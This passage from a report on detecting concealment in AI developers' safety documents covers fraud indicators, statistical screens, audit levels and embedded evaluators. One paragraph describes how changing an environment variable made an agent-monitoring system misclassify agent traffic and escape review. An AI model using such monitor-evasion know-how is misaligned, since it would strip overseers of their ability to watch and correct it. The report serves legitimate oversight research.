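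An omission that all three companies share is weak evidence against any one of them. An omission deserves more attention if competitors report the missing detail, and the most if the developer itself reported it last time. All three models are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so a reviewer should repeat the comparison with current documents.

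The same study describes a choice that looks suspicious but was probably innocent. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with a single correct answer each, and reported that it scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement in a dangerous ability. But SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI had released the report, and OpenAI had stated which format it used. The report still gave readers a misleading picture, which only an outside test corrected.

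### The indicator sheet

There does not seem to be a published list of fraud indicators specific to AI developers. The sheet below is original to this report and draws on ISA 240, STREAM and the other sources above. Its innocent explanations and follow-up questions are partly inference, and nobody has tested it on real documents.

Good follow-up questions are easy for an honest developer to answer from existing records, but would require a dishonest one to create a new false record. For example, asking to see the threshold's edit history is better than asking whether the developer changed the threshold to pass.

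**Part one: conditions at the developer**

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| The company announced a launch date before testing ended (pressure) | Most products have launch dates, and the company may have left room for delay | Has a safety result ever moved a launch, and who could have moved this one? |
| A funding round or share sale closes near the launch (pressure) | AI companies raise money so often that the dates overlap by chance | Did the company promise investors a launch date or a safety result before testers had finished? |
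| The model scored close to a threshold that would block the launch (pressure) | Models keep improving, so some will land just below a limit | Did anyone repeat, rescore or exclude runs after seeing the first score, and under what rule? |
| The people who sign the safety conclusion earn a bonus for an on-time launch (pressure) | All staff may receive the same bonus | Would they have lost money by reporting a higher risk? |
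| One team runs the tests and approves the results (opportunity) | Few people have the expertise, especially at a small company | Who outside the team has seen the raw results, and has that person ever overruled the team? |
| Safety staff or lawyers left shortly before publication (opportunity) | Competitors recruited them | What were they working on, and will the company let them speak freely to the reviewer? |
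| The conclusion rests on judgements that outsiders cannot check (opportunity) | No reliable test exists yet | Who controlled the model during testing, and could a second expert reach the same conclusion from the written record? |
| The company left a known weakness in its testing unrepaired (rationalisation) | Engineers had more serious problems to fix first | Who decided to wait, and did that person write down a reason at the time? |

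**Part two: the document**

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| A test from the last system card has disappeared | The test had become too easy or contained errors | Did anyone run it on the new model, and what was the score? |
| A threshold changed after testers had results | New evidence showed that the old limit was wrong | When did somebody first propose the change, and on which side of the old limit was the model? |
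| The developer used an easier format or fewer questions than the test's designers recommend | The recommendation came later, or the short version was cheaper | Who chose the version, and are there scores for the other one? |
| Elicitation details are missing | They would help attackers or competitors | Will the developer show them to an independent party that can vouch for them publicly? |
| There is no sample size, number of runs or margin of error | The authors were in a hurry or worked from a summary | Can the reviewer see the scores from every run, including discarded ones? |
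| The authors do not identify the version they tested | They tested a near-final version to meet the deadline | Which checkpoint was it, and what changed before release? |
| The card came out after the model | Writing or legal review took longer than expected | When were the results final, and what did editors change afterwards? |
| Another company statement contradicts the card | The authors had different versions, tools or dates in mind | What evidence did each author use, and had either seen the other's? |

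A reviewer should not add up the rows to get a score, because several of them can have the same cause. The most common cause may well be haste. McCaslin and colleagues note that many different teams test models under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. A rushed team could easily publish late, leave out the number of runs and forget to name the checkpoint, which would fill three rows without dishonesty.

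The search for changed thresholds should be broader than the table suggests. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed that a rule's meaning can be in doubt even when its wording stays the same, so the reviewer should also ask how staff applied the rule to the previous model.

Contradictions between statements are probably the most useful indicator for an outsider, since finding them takes no special access. One of the warning signs in ISA 240 is a company that gives analysts optimistic projections while its internal forecasts are lower. An AI developer has a reason to describe the same ability in opposite ways, because it wants customers to think that a model is an excellent laboratory assistant and readers of the system card to think that the model would be of little help to someone making a weapon. Both descriptions can be true, but they rely on a distinction between ordinary and dangerous laboratory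 work that the developer should be able to explain.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, publishes a system card for its new model, Heron 3, eleven days after the launch. Larkfield concludes that Heron 3 does not reach the company's threshold for biological risk. Its main evidence is that the model scored 62% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Larkfield treats any score below 65% as ruling out expert-level help. It says it used "standard elicitation" but does not give the number of questions or runs.

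The limit was 60% in the card for Heron 2, seven months earlier. That card also included a second test, on planning experiments with viruses, which Larkfield has dropped. Larkfield says on its sales page that Heron 3 "works like a senior virologist at your bench". According to press reports, the company closed a funding round a week after the launch, and its head of biological testing had left two months before.

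The funding round and the departure, both from part one of the sheet, are reasons to check the biology claim first, but they would look the same if the card were accurate.

The reviewer looks into the threshold before the document's other problems, because Heron 3 passes under the new limit and fails under the old one. The reviewer asks for the framework's edit history and the time of the first test result. If staff proposed 65% in March, after an outside laboratory had found errors in the human baseline, and testing began in April, the change was probably honest, though Larkfield should still have mentioned it. If the first score arrived on 2 May and a product manager proposed 65% on 6 May, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that somebody changed the limit to fit the result.

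The missing sample size matters even if the new limit is sound. If Heron 3 answered 50 questions once each, a score of 62% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 75%. With 500 questions, the interval is still about 58% to 66%. Bringing the upper end down to 65% would take around a thousand independent questions. Larkfield may therefore have claimed more than its test could show, without intending to deceive anyone.

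Larkfield says it dropped the virus-planning test because Heron 2 had already scored 93%, which left little room to measure progress. That is a normal reason to retire a test of general ability, but it is less reassuring in a safety document, because a 93% score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show that the model lacks that knowledge. By dropping the test, Larkfield removed what was probably the most worrying number in the card. The reviewer should ask for Heron 3's score, or ask Larkfield to run the test if there isn't one.

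The explanation for the sales page is that the product team gave Heron 3 a tool for searching scientific papers, while the safety team tested it without one. Neither team lied, but customers can use a more capable system than the one the card describes. This is a misstatement, and a serious one if the tool raises the score by more than three points. Nothing so far suggests it was intentional, though the reviewer would want to find out whether the safety team knew about the tool before publication.

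The eleven-day delay may mean nothing. If the drafts differ only in formatting and legal wording, the reviewer can cross it off the sheet. If an earlier draft included the virus-planning test, the reviewer should find out who removed it and why. Larkfield should be able to produce the drafts within a day or two. If it takes three weeks, the reviewer should add that delay to the sheet too, because the IAASB lists unusual delays in providing information as a warning sign.

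## How well risk indicators predict fraud

A reviewer who fills in the indicator sheet for a developer like Larkfield gets a list of suspicious features but cannot tell how much they raise the probability of fraud. Nobody can measure that for AI developers yet. Researchers in accounting and medicine can estimate it roughly, because they have cases where figures were later shown, or officially alleged, to be false. Their studies suggest that warning signs help somewhat in detecting fraud, though less than a reviewer might hope, and that a checklist can make people worse at using them.

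### Checklists in the hands of auditors

In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Auditors who used a standard list of risk factors rated the risk of fraud lower than those who had no list.

The experiment gave every auditor a fraud case, so it did not test whether the list also reduced suspicion of honest companies, which would have been a benefit. Karen Pincus's older experiment, published in 1989, included both an honest case and a fraudulent one. Auditors with a red-flag questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform range of warning signs than auditors without one, but they did no better on the honest case and did worse on the fraudulent one.

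Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first, probably explains part of this. A reviewer with a sixteen-item checklist will look into those items but may never consider something that isn't listed, such as a contractor who earned more when the model passed.

Reviewers also give strong signs less weight when they appear in a long list. People tend to judge a company by how closely it resembles a typical fraud, so an irrelevant detail that doesn't fit, such as a cut in company holidays, can lower their estimate of the risk when it should have no effect. Psychologists call this dilution. If Larkfield's product manager proposed the new threshold four days after the first test score, that fact would be stronger evidence than the rest of the sheet combined, but a reviewer who had just written "nothing unusual" a dozen times might give it too little weight.

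A dozen clear answers are evidence of honesty only if a dishonest developer would probably have given different ones, but someone who plans to conceal something is likely to tidy up the visible details first.

Defenders of structured methods can reply that the problem is how people combine the answers. Bell and Carcello (2000) instead combined them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their model assessed 77 fraud cases more accurately than practising auditors did, and showed no significant difference from them on the honest cases. Fixed weights prevent much of the dilution, since an irrelevant factor gets a weight near zero and an absent flag lowers the estimate only as far as past cases justify. However, they don't help detect a type of fraud that none of the inputs captures.

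Open discussion is better suited than a checklist to identifying possible frauds. ISA 240 requires an audit team to discuss how and where the client's accounts could contain fraud. In an experiment Tina Carpenter published in 2007, audit teams came up with better ideas about possible frauds than their members had produced alone, and they raised their risk ratings, particularly when fraud was present. Reviewers of a system card could likewise discuss how the developer might have misled its readers, and write down their answers, before opening the checklist.

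A higher risk rating is of little use if the reviewer then runs the usual tests. Asare and Wright found that auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective procedures, although they were more inclined to consult fraud specialists. Auditors who started from a standard audit programme also designed weaker tests for the fraud than those who started without one. An AI reviewer who distrusts a biology score but only reruns the developer's questions with the developer's prompts would make much the same mistake.

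### The F-score

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, produced the model that later researchers have used as a benchmark. They read 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had allegedly misstated their accounts. The simplest version of their model compares 494 firm-years (one company's accounts for one year) with overstated earnings to 132,967 others.

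The model uses seven figures from the accounts, including the growth in money owed by customers, whether the company issued securities that year, and the share of assets that are "soft". Soft assets are anything other than cash or property and equipment, so their value depends more on managers' assumptions. The model multiplies each figure by a weight and adds the results to a constant to get a total, *v*. The probability of misstatement is then e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*). Dividing this by the average rate, 0.37%, gives the F-score, so a company with a score of 1 has average risk.

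Enron, one of the most famous accounting frauds in history, had a *v* of −4.575 in 2000. That gives an F-score of 2.76, which is in the "high risk" band, but an estimated probability of misstatement of only 1.02%.

With the cutoff at 1, the F-score catches 68.6% of misstating firm-years and wrongly flags 36.3% of the rest. Because misstatement is so rare, only 339 of the 48,621 flagged firm-years, or 0.7%, are real cases. Raising the cutoff to 2.45 cuts the false-alarm rate to 5% and doubles the share of flagged firm-years that are real cases to 1.4%, but the model then misses four out of five misstatements. The model did about as well on later data. With variables chosen using data up to 1998, it caught 73.8% of misstating firm-years from 1999 to 2002 and wrongly flagged 38.3% of the others.

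Such a screen can still be worth using if investigations are cheap. Dechow and colleagues calculate that if an investigation costs $1 and always finds the truth, checking every company that scores above 1 pays off when a missed misstatement costs more than $143. In AI, asking for a threshold's edit history takes a few hours, and the harm from a concealed dangerous ability could be far more than 143 times the value of that time. The same arithmetic would not justify a month-long investigation of every developer with a late system card.

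Some of the companies counted as false alarms may have misstated their accounts without being caught. The SEC has a limited budget and pursues cases with strong evidence, and the data treat companies it didn't catch as honest, so the model predicts misstatement that the SEC also caught. The average F-score of misstating companies was already about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement, compared with 1.9 during it and 1.0 afterwards. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers used up the flexibility in accounting rules before they misstated. The score may therefore pick up optimistic judgement as well as outright falsehood, and any scoring sheet that a reviewer applied to system cards probably would too.

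The study offers mixed support for treating fundraising as a sign of pressure. Misstating companies raised more money than other companies, but no more than they had raised in earlier years. Fundraising therefore helped to identify which companies were more likely to misstate, but not in which year. Because the data are annual, they cannot show whether a funding round in the same week as a launch is a useful indicator.

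More elaborate models have not clearly done much better. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, re-examined a study by Yang Bao and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on 28 raw accounting figures. The SEC had alleged fraud in about 0.7% of the firm-years in their data. For each year from 2003 to 2008, they picked the 1% of companies with the highest scores, about 60 a year, and 4.5% of these were confirmed cases.

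Walker then noticed that 17 of the 413 fraud cases had two identification numbers. The model could learn from the early years of a fraud under one number and then be credited with detecting its later years under the other. When he restored the original numbers, the success rate fell to 2.5%, slightly below the 2.63% the study reported for an older model. Bao's team told him that the second number marked frauds with a gap between years in their sample, and later published a reply. Even in the original results, more than 95% of the companies the model ranked as most suspicious had no enforcement action for that year.

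In *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues report that a newer model with added audit variables and qualitative features predicts misstatements one and two years ahead better than the benchmarks do. If this result holds up, richer information improves prediction. But the researchers could identify which information helped only because they had past misstatements to learn from.

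### Screening clinical trials

Medical reviewers are in a position closer to that of someone reviewing AI safety documentation, since they read a published report of an experiment and often cannot see the raw data. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) gives them a tool for deciding which clinical trials are too doubtful to include in a summary of the evidence. The team narrowed 76 possible checks to 21 after more than 130 people rated them in each of two rounds.

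Several checks require only arithmetic. If 20 patients each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. A reviewer can check a system card the same way. A model that answers 50 questions once each, with no partial credit, can score 60% or 62% but not 61%. An impossible figure is much stronger evidence of a misstatement than a funding round is, though a typing error could produce one just as easily as fabrication could.

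Two reviewers using the tool separately judge each group of checks as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, then agree on an overall judgement without a scoring formula. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that the tool "has not been designed as a diagnostic test for fraud", because a reviewer usually cannot rule out honest error. Of the 40 people who tried a draft, 37 thought their judgements were reasonable, but this does not show that the judgements were correct.

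Nobody knows the tool's detection rate, and measuring it would be hard. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against testing whether the tool picks out trials that journals later retracted, because retraction is itself a subjective and somewhat arbitrary decision. If the tool raises concerns about a trial that is still in print, the journal may have failed to retract it.

An earlier stage of the project showed how easily poorly chosen checks can raise suspicion. Assessors applied 72 checks to 95 trials and had some concerns about 25% of the trials and serious concerns about another 6%. However, 81% of the trials failed or possibly failed a check on whether the data were public. A check that most trials fail does little to distinguish fabricated trials from genuine ones, and the final tool omits it. Assessors also found many checks difficult to understand or apply, which may have made them too suspicious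 of some trials.

Another tool tests how researchers respond to requests. Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023), in *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, screened 374 trials partly by whether the investigators shared their protocol, ethics approval and patient data when asked. A reviewer has to ask to get this evidence, and such a request is harder to prepare for than a question about the published text.

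Access to raw data seems to matter more for detecting fraud than any checklist. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) cites John Carlisle's finding that 44% of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* contained false data and 26% were entirely fabricated. Those percentages cover only the trials for which Carlisle could examine individual patients' data. Among the trials for which he had only summaries, he found false data in about 2%. The groups may not have been comparable, since an editor has more reason to ask for raw data when a trial looks doubtful, but the gap is so large that Carlisle probably missed a lot of false data when he had only summaries.

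### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5% of safety documents contain fraud, and a screen flags 60% of those and 15% of the honest ones. Out of 2,000 documents, 100 are fraudulent, and the screen flags 60 of them. It also flags 285 of the 1,900 honest ones. Only 60 of the 345 flagged documents, or about 17%, are fraudulent. A reviewer who publicly accused the developer of each flagged document would be wrong in about five of six cases.

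A clean result also provides limited reassurance. The screen passes 1,655 documents, 40 of them fraudulent, so a clean result lowers the probability of fraud from 5% to about 2.4%.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Flagged documents that are fraudulent | Unflagged documents that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 2.4% |
| Only 1% of documents contain fraud | 4% | 0.5% |
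| 20% of documents contain fraud | 50% | 10.5% |
| The screen catches 40% of frauds | 12% | 3.6% |
| The screen catches 90% of frauds | 24% | 0.6% |
| The screen flags 5% of honest documents | 39% | 2.2% |
| The screen flags 30% of honest documents | 10% | 2.9% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 5% makes a flag far more informative than raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% does, because honest documents far outnumber dishonest ones. This is a good reason to look for an innocent explanation before counting a flag. Raising the detection rate also makes a clean result stronger evidence that a document is honest.

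The assumed screen is fairly optimistic. When the F-score caught 51% of misstating firm-years, it also flagged about 20% of the others. At those rates, if 5% of documents were fraudulent, only 12% of flagged documents would be fraudulent. No one knows whether 5% is the right rate to assume for AI developers. Rates in the SEC cases and Carlisle's trials range from under 1% to 44%, depending on the field and on how thoroughly people looked.

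A second check can sharply increase the share of flagged documents that are fraudulent. If a reviewer applies another test with the same error rates to the flagged documents, about 46% of those that fail both tests are fraudulent. This works only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons, so two indicators on the sheet that haste alone could explain do not count as separate tests. The developer's dated test logs would be a better second check, since haste does not change when a test ran.

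### No confirmed cases to learn from

No one can yet fit or test an indicator sheet on confirmed AI safety frauds, because no body of such cases exists. The public cases so far are mostly allegations that the developer disputes and mistakes that the developer says were honest. Estimating a 60% detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 90 confirmed frauds, assuming they were independent. Dechow and colleagues, by contrast, had more than two decades of enforcement releases to draw on.

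It would also be hard to keep the test data independent of the training data. A handful of companies publish most of the important system cards, so if a model were trained on one year's cards and tested on the next year's, the same developers would appear in both sets. The model could learn to recognise a company's habits instead of signs of fraud, which is the problem Walker found in Bao's data.

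Public scorecards do not fill the gap because, like STREAM, they measure disclosure. The best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, comes from a research team centred on Stanford University and scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM published far more, but nobody tested whether the information was true. A reviewer can use a low score to see which questions remain open. It could indicate fraud only if dishonest developers disclose less than honest ones, and there are no confirmed cases to test that against.

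Developers can also read any sheet that reviewers publish. Wilkinson and colleagues considered whether their tool would teach people to forge more convincing trials. They expect it to deter and detect many more fakes than it creates, because many fabricators have assumed that nobody would check. Large AI companies already expect scrutiny, so the balance between catching fakes and helping forgers may be less favourable for them. Forgers may not need much help, though. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) warns that fabricated clinical data can look statistically plausible.

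Reviewers could start to collect the missing evidence by examining a random sample of documents in depth, much as researchers rechecked pollution readings in an experiment with auditors in Gujarat, India. They would learn the false-alarm rate first. If most documents are sound, about 50 would be enough to estimate a 15% rate to within ten percentage points. Reviewers would need to record every flag they raised, including those the developer quickly explained away.

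## What a review can rule out at each level of access

One in-depth review may only let the reviewer send questions to a model, while another lets them open the company's records and question its staff. Financial auditors use a formula to decide how much they can tolerate missing. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels of access and effort for AI audits. Only the upper two address deliberate concealment, and no one has yet done an audit at either level.

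### The audit risk model

Auditors check samples, so some misstatements will always get past them. The audit risk model helps them decide how thorough to be:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a document would contain a material misstatement if the company had no checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks would miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it as well. Multiplying the three gives the chance that the document contains a material misstatement that neither the company nor the auditor catches. An auditor can estimate inherent and control risk but can directly change only detection risk, by testing more or better.

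Suppose a reviewer of a system card will accept an audit risk of 5%. Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to run and interpret, so the reviewer puts inherent risk at 80%. The developer's internal reviewers catch about half of all mistakes, which makes control risk 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the internal reviewers missed only a quarter of mistakes, the limit would be 25%.

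An audit risk of 5% means that 5% of all documents reviewed, not 5% of those approved, are misstated and still get approved. If 40 of 100 system cards reach the reviewer with a misstatement and the reviewer catches 35 of them, the reviewer approves the other 5 along with the 60 sound cards. About 7.7% of the approved cards are then wrong.

The formula suits honest mistakes better than fraud. A colleague's check can catch a score that an engineer mistyped, but a senior manager who wants to deceive can overrule that colleague. Control risk then rises to 100%, and the reviewer must cut detection risk to 6.25% to meet the same 5% target. The manager can also raise detection risk by withholding or forging the records that the reviewer tests. If tests that miss 12.5% of honest mistakes miss 60% of concealed ones, audit risk becomes 0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 48%, almost ten times the target. The 60% is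 illustrative, because nobody has measured that rate for AI reviews.

The formula can also give a low audit risk just because fraud is rare. If the reviewer uses the earlier guess that 5% of documents contain fraud as the inherent risk, the audit risk is 5% before the reviewer starts work. But a hidden result about biological weapons could do far more harm than a mistyped score, so the reviewer should set a lower target audit risk for hidden results of that kind. With a target of 0.5%, detection risk could be no more than 10%.

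Reading a random sample of records rarely rules out concealment. If 2 of a developer's 200 decision records show that somebody hid a result, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about an 81% chance of missing both. The reviewer would have to read 137 to reduce that chance to 10%. If the developer chooses the 20 records, it can leave out the 2 that show the concealment.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

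Brundage and colleagues call their scheme AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost and readiness estimates date from January 2026, and they report "very high uncertainty" about the costs.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
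| **Access to models** | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs | Full access to the internals of all models; training data; detailed records of computing use | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspection of models, training data and deployment settings |
| **Access to the company** | Written representations; a limited number of internal documents | Safety cases, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams |
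| **Main methods** | The auditor's own tests; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the developer's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
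| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Any intentional concealment | Sophisticated fraud; long-running concealment; problems outside the sample | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves collusion among several parties | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |
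| **Expected to be ready** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in what auditors take on trust. Larkfield, the invented developer from the worked example, raised its threshold from 60% to 65%. Suppose it did this after seeing its model's score but now claims it did so before.

At AAL-1, auditors would run their own questions and might well reproduce the 62% score. Their only evidence for the date of the threshold would probably be a written representation, which is a signed, unchecked statement by Larkfield's staff. AAL-1 auditors take such statements largely at face value, so their detection risk for a deliberate lie is close to 100%, and readers could not tell from a clean report whether Larkfield had lied.

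AAL-2 auditors draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence. They would ask for the decision records and interview the product manager, and they would find the true date if Larkfield had not altered the edit history. But they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a carefully backdated record. They can catch some deliberate misstatements, such as cherry-picked results, if nobody has worked hard to hide the evidence.

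At AAL-3, auditors would have been reading Larkfield's messages about safety as staff sent them. They would probably have seen the proposal to move the threshold on the day the product manager made it, and Larkfield could not easily have rewritten a record that outsiders had already read. Staff could still have arranged the change on their private phones. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader, who expects the company to exploit any opportunity to cheat, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

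Only AAL-4 is designed on the assumption that the company will cheat if it can. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check Larkfield's logs, and any tampering with the logs would be detectable. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea partly from arms control, and think such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. They call AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult. Catching "most concealment" is therefore a design goal for AAL-3, and may prove optimistic.

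Higher levels also reduce what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An audit could correctly find that a developer's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model running inside the company with fewer restrictions. An audit could also go out of date when engineers give the product a new tool. AAL-1 rules out only some of these errors, even if everyone at the company is honest.

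For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Both levels are affordable and would catch a good deal of carelessness, but neither is meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors.

### What reviewers had achieved by December 2026

Reviewers do not seem to have met the mid-2026 date for AAL-2. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's March 2026 review as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

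In the March pilot, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The finding is good evidence that embedded evaluators can spot errors that remote testers would miss. It provides little evidence about concealment, because there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had hidden the flaw.

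In the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, investigators could not query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly. They worked from datasets OpenAI supplied and had to ask for a more complete set of transcripts because of limitations in the first. In this respect, their access was closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, even though they were on site.

The companies promised much more access in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman promised similar access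 at OpenAI. A few days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including one-to-one conversations with staff and direct contact with the company's board.

METR's team of six at Anthropic probably comes closest to what Amodei described. Its access seems at least as deep as AAL-2 requires, but the team started only in October, and an AAL-2 audit takes months.

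OpenAI's four assessments meet some of the conditions for AAL-2. According to the company's blog post, which ITPro quotes, assessors can receive source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's four months should also be long enough. But the subjects are narrow. OpenAI says, in a footnote that Zvi quotes, that METR's study of one training run is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

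A more serious criticism from Zvi is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such a check was central to Amodei's proposal and is also part of AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an AAL-2 review finding that the developer followed its own release procedure. OpenAI calls these assessments a first phase. It and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with a review that lasts about eight weeks and has broader access.

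No review published by December 2026 appears to meet all the conditions of AAL-2, although several now under way meet some of them. AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. It would need auditors with authority to examine anything, a reliable account of how the developer uses its computing power, and payment from someone other than the developer. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will fund that work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

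An agreed scope is a serious weakness in a review for concealment, since a developer can hide something by keeping it outside the scope. Employee-like access has a similar limit, because an evaluator who sees only what staff see won't find a test result that three executives keep from their staff. The evaluator might still notice a gap, such as computing time that no reported test accounts for.

### Cost, confidentiality and false comfort

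Five AAL-1 audits a year would cost a developer $1.5–3 million on the paper's estimates, which may not be far below the price of AAL-3. Large developers can afford either. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

Embedding evaluators is limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by money. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be relatively heavier for evaluators than for developers, because few organisations can do this work and embedding staff takes them away from other tests and research. They suggest that standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would save time. They also note that incidents are expensive, and quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face attack caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This supports spending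 more on prevention, but nobody can say whether an embedded evaluator would have stopped the attack.

Nonprofit evaluators also need funding to work independently. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay them and says they need a viable business model.

Developers also worry about leaks. An embedded evaluator may overhear conversations unrelated to the review and could later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems, and certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. For AI, the measures under discussion include having the developer's employees observe evaluators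 as they work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

Having an observer watch the evaluators to prevent leaks could make concealment easier, because the observer can see which files they open and warn a dishonest manager what to hide next. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. One compromise would be to log everything the evaluators do but let the developer read the log only if it suspects a leak.

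Sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

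Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. These might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but they would also make reporting selective, because developers would tend to withdraw from reviews that went badly. If the developer and evaluators announced every review at the start, readers could at least see which reviews had never produced a report.

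A company that volunteers for review also takes a legal risk. Courts can order the release of what evaluators find, as a US court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A developer that refuses review avoids this risk, which is a good argument for making reviews compulsory. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws to set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. He also asked an expert group to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit.

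The objection about false comfort is harder to answer. In the White House accord of September 2026, developers pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A three-week AAL-1 review might satisfy that wording just as a multiyear audit would. A customer who hears that an auditor has assessed the company may assume the auditor looked for lies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

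Some evaluators share this concern. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports embedding but says it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Better access also doesn't make a poor test more informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers test a model. A developer could therefore pass even an AAL-4 audit by honestly reporting a test that predicts very little.

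Brundage and colleagues intend a stated level to show readers which assumptions nobody has tested. This works only for readers who know what the levels mean, and few customers will look them up. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

A report is more useful when it states the untested assumption right next to the conclusion. An AAL-1 report on Larkfield might read: "The model scored 62% in our test, below Larkfield's 65% threshold. Larkfield told us that it set the threshold before testing began, and we did not check this."

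## Checking records, decisions and staff accounts

To replace "we did not check this" with a finding, a reviewer needs evidence that the developer could not easily have made up. To find out whether Larkfield raised its threshold before or after staff saw the model's score, the reviewer has to rely on records and people's memories, and some of these are much easier to falsify than others.

### Ranking the evidence

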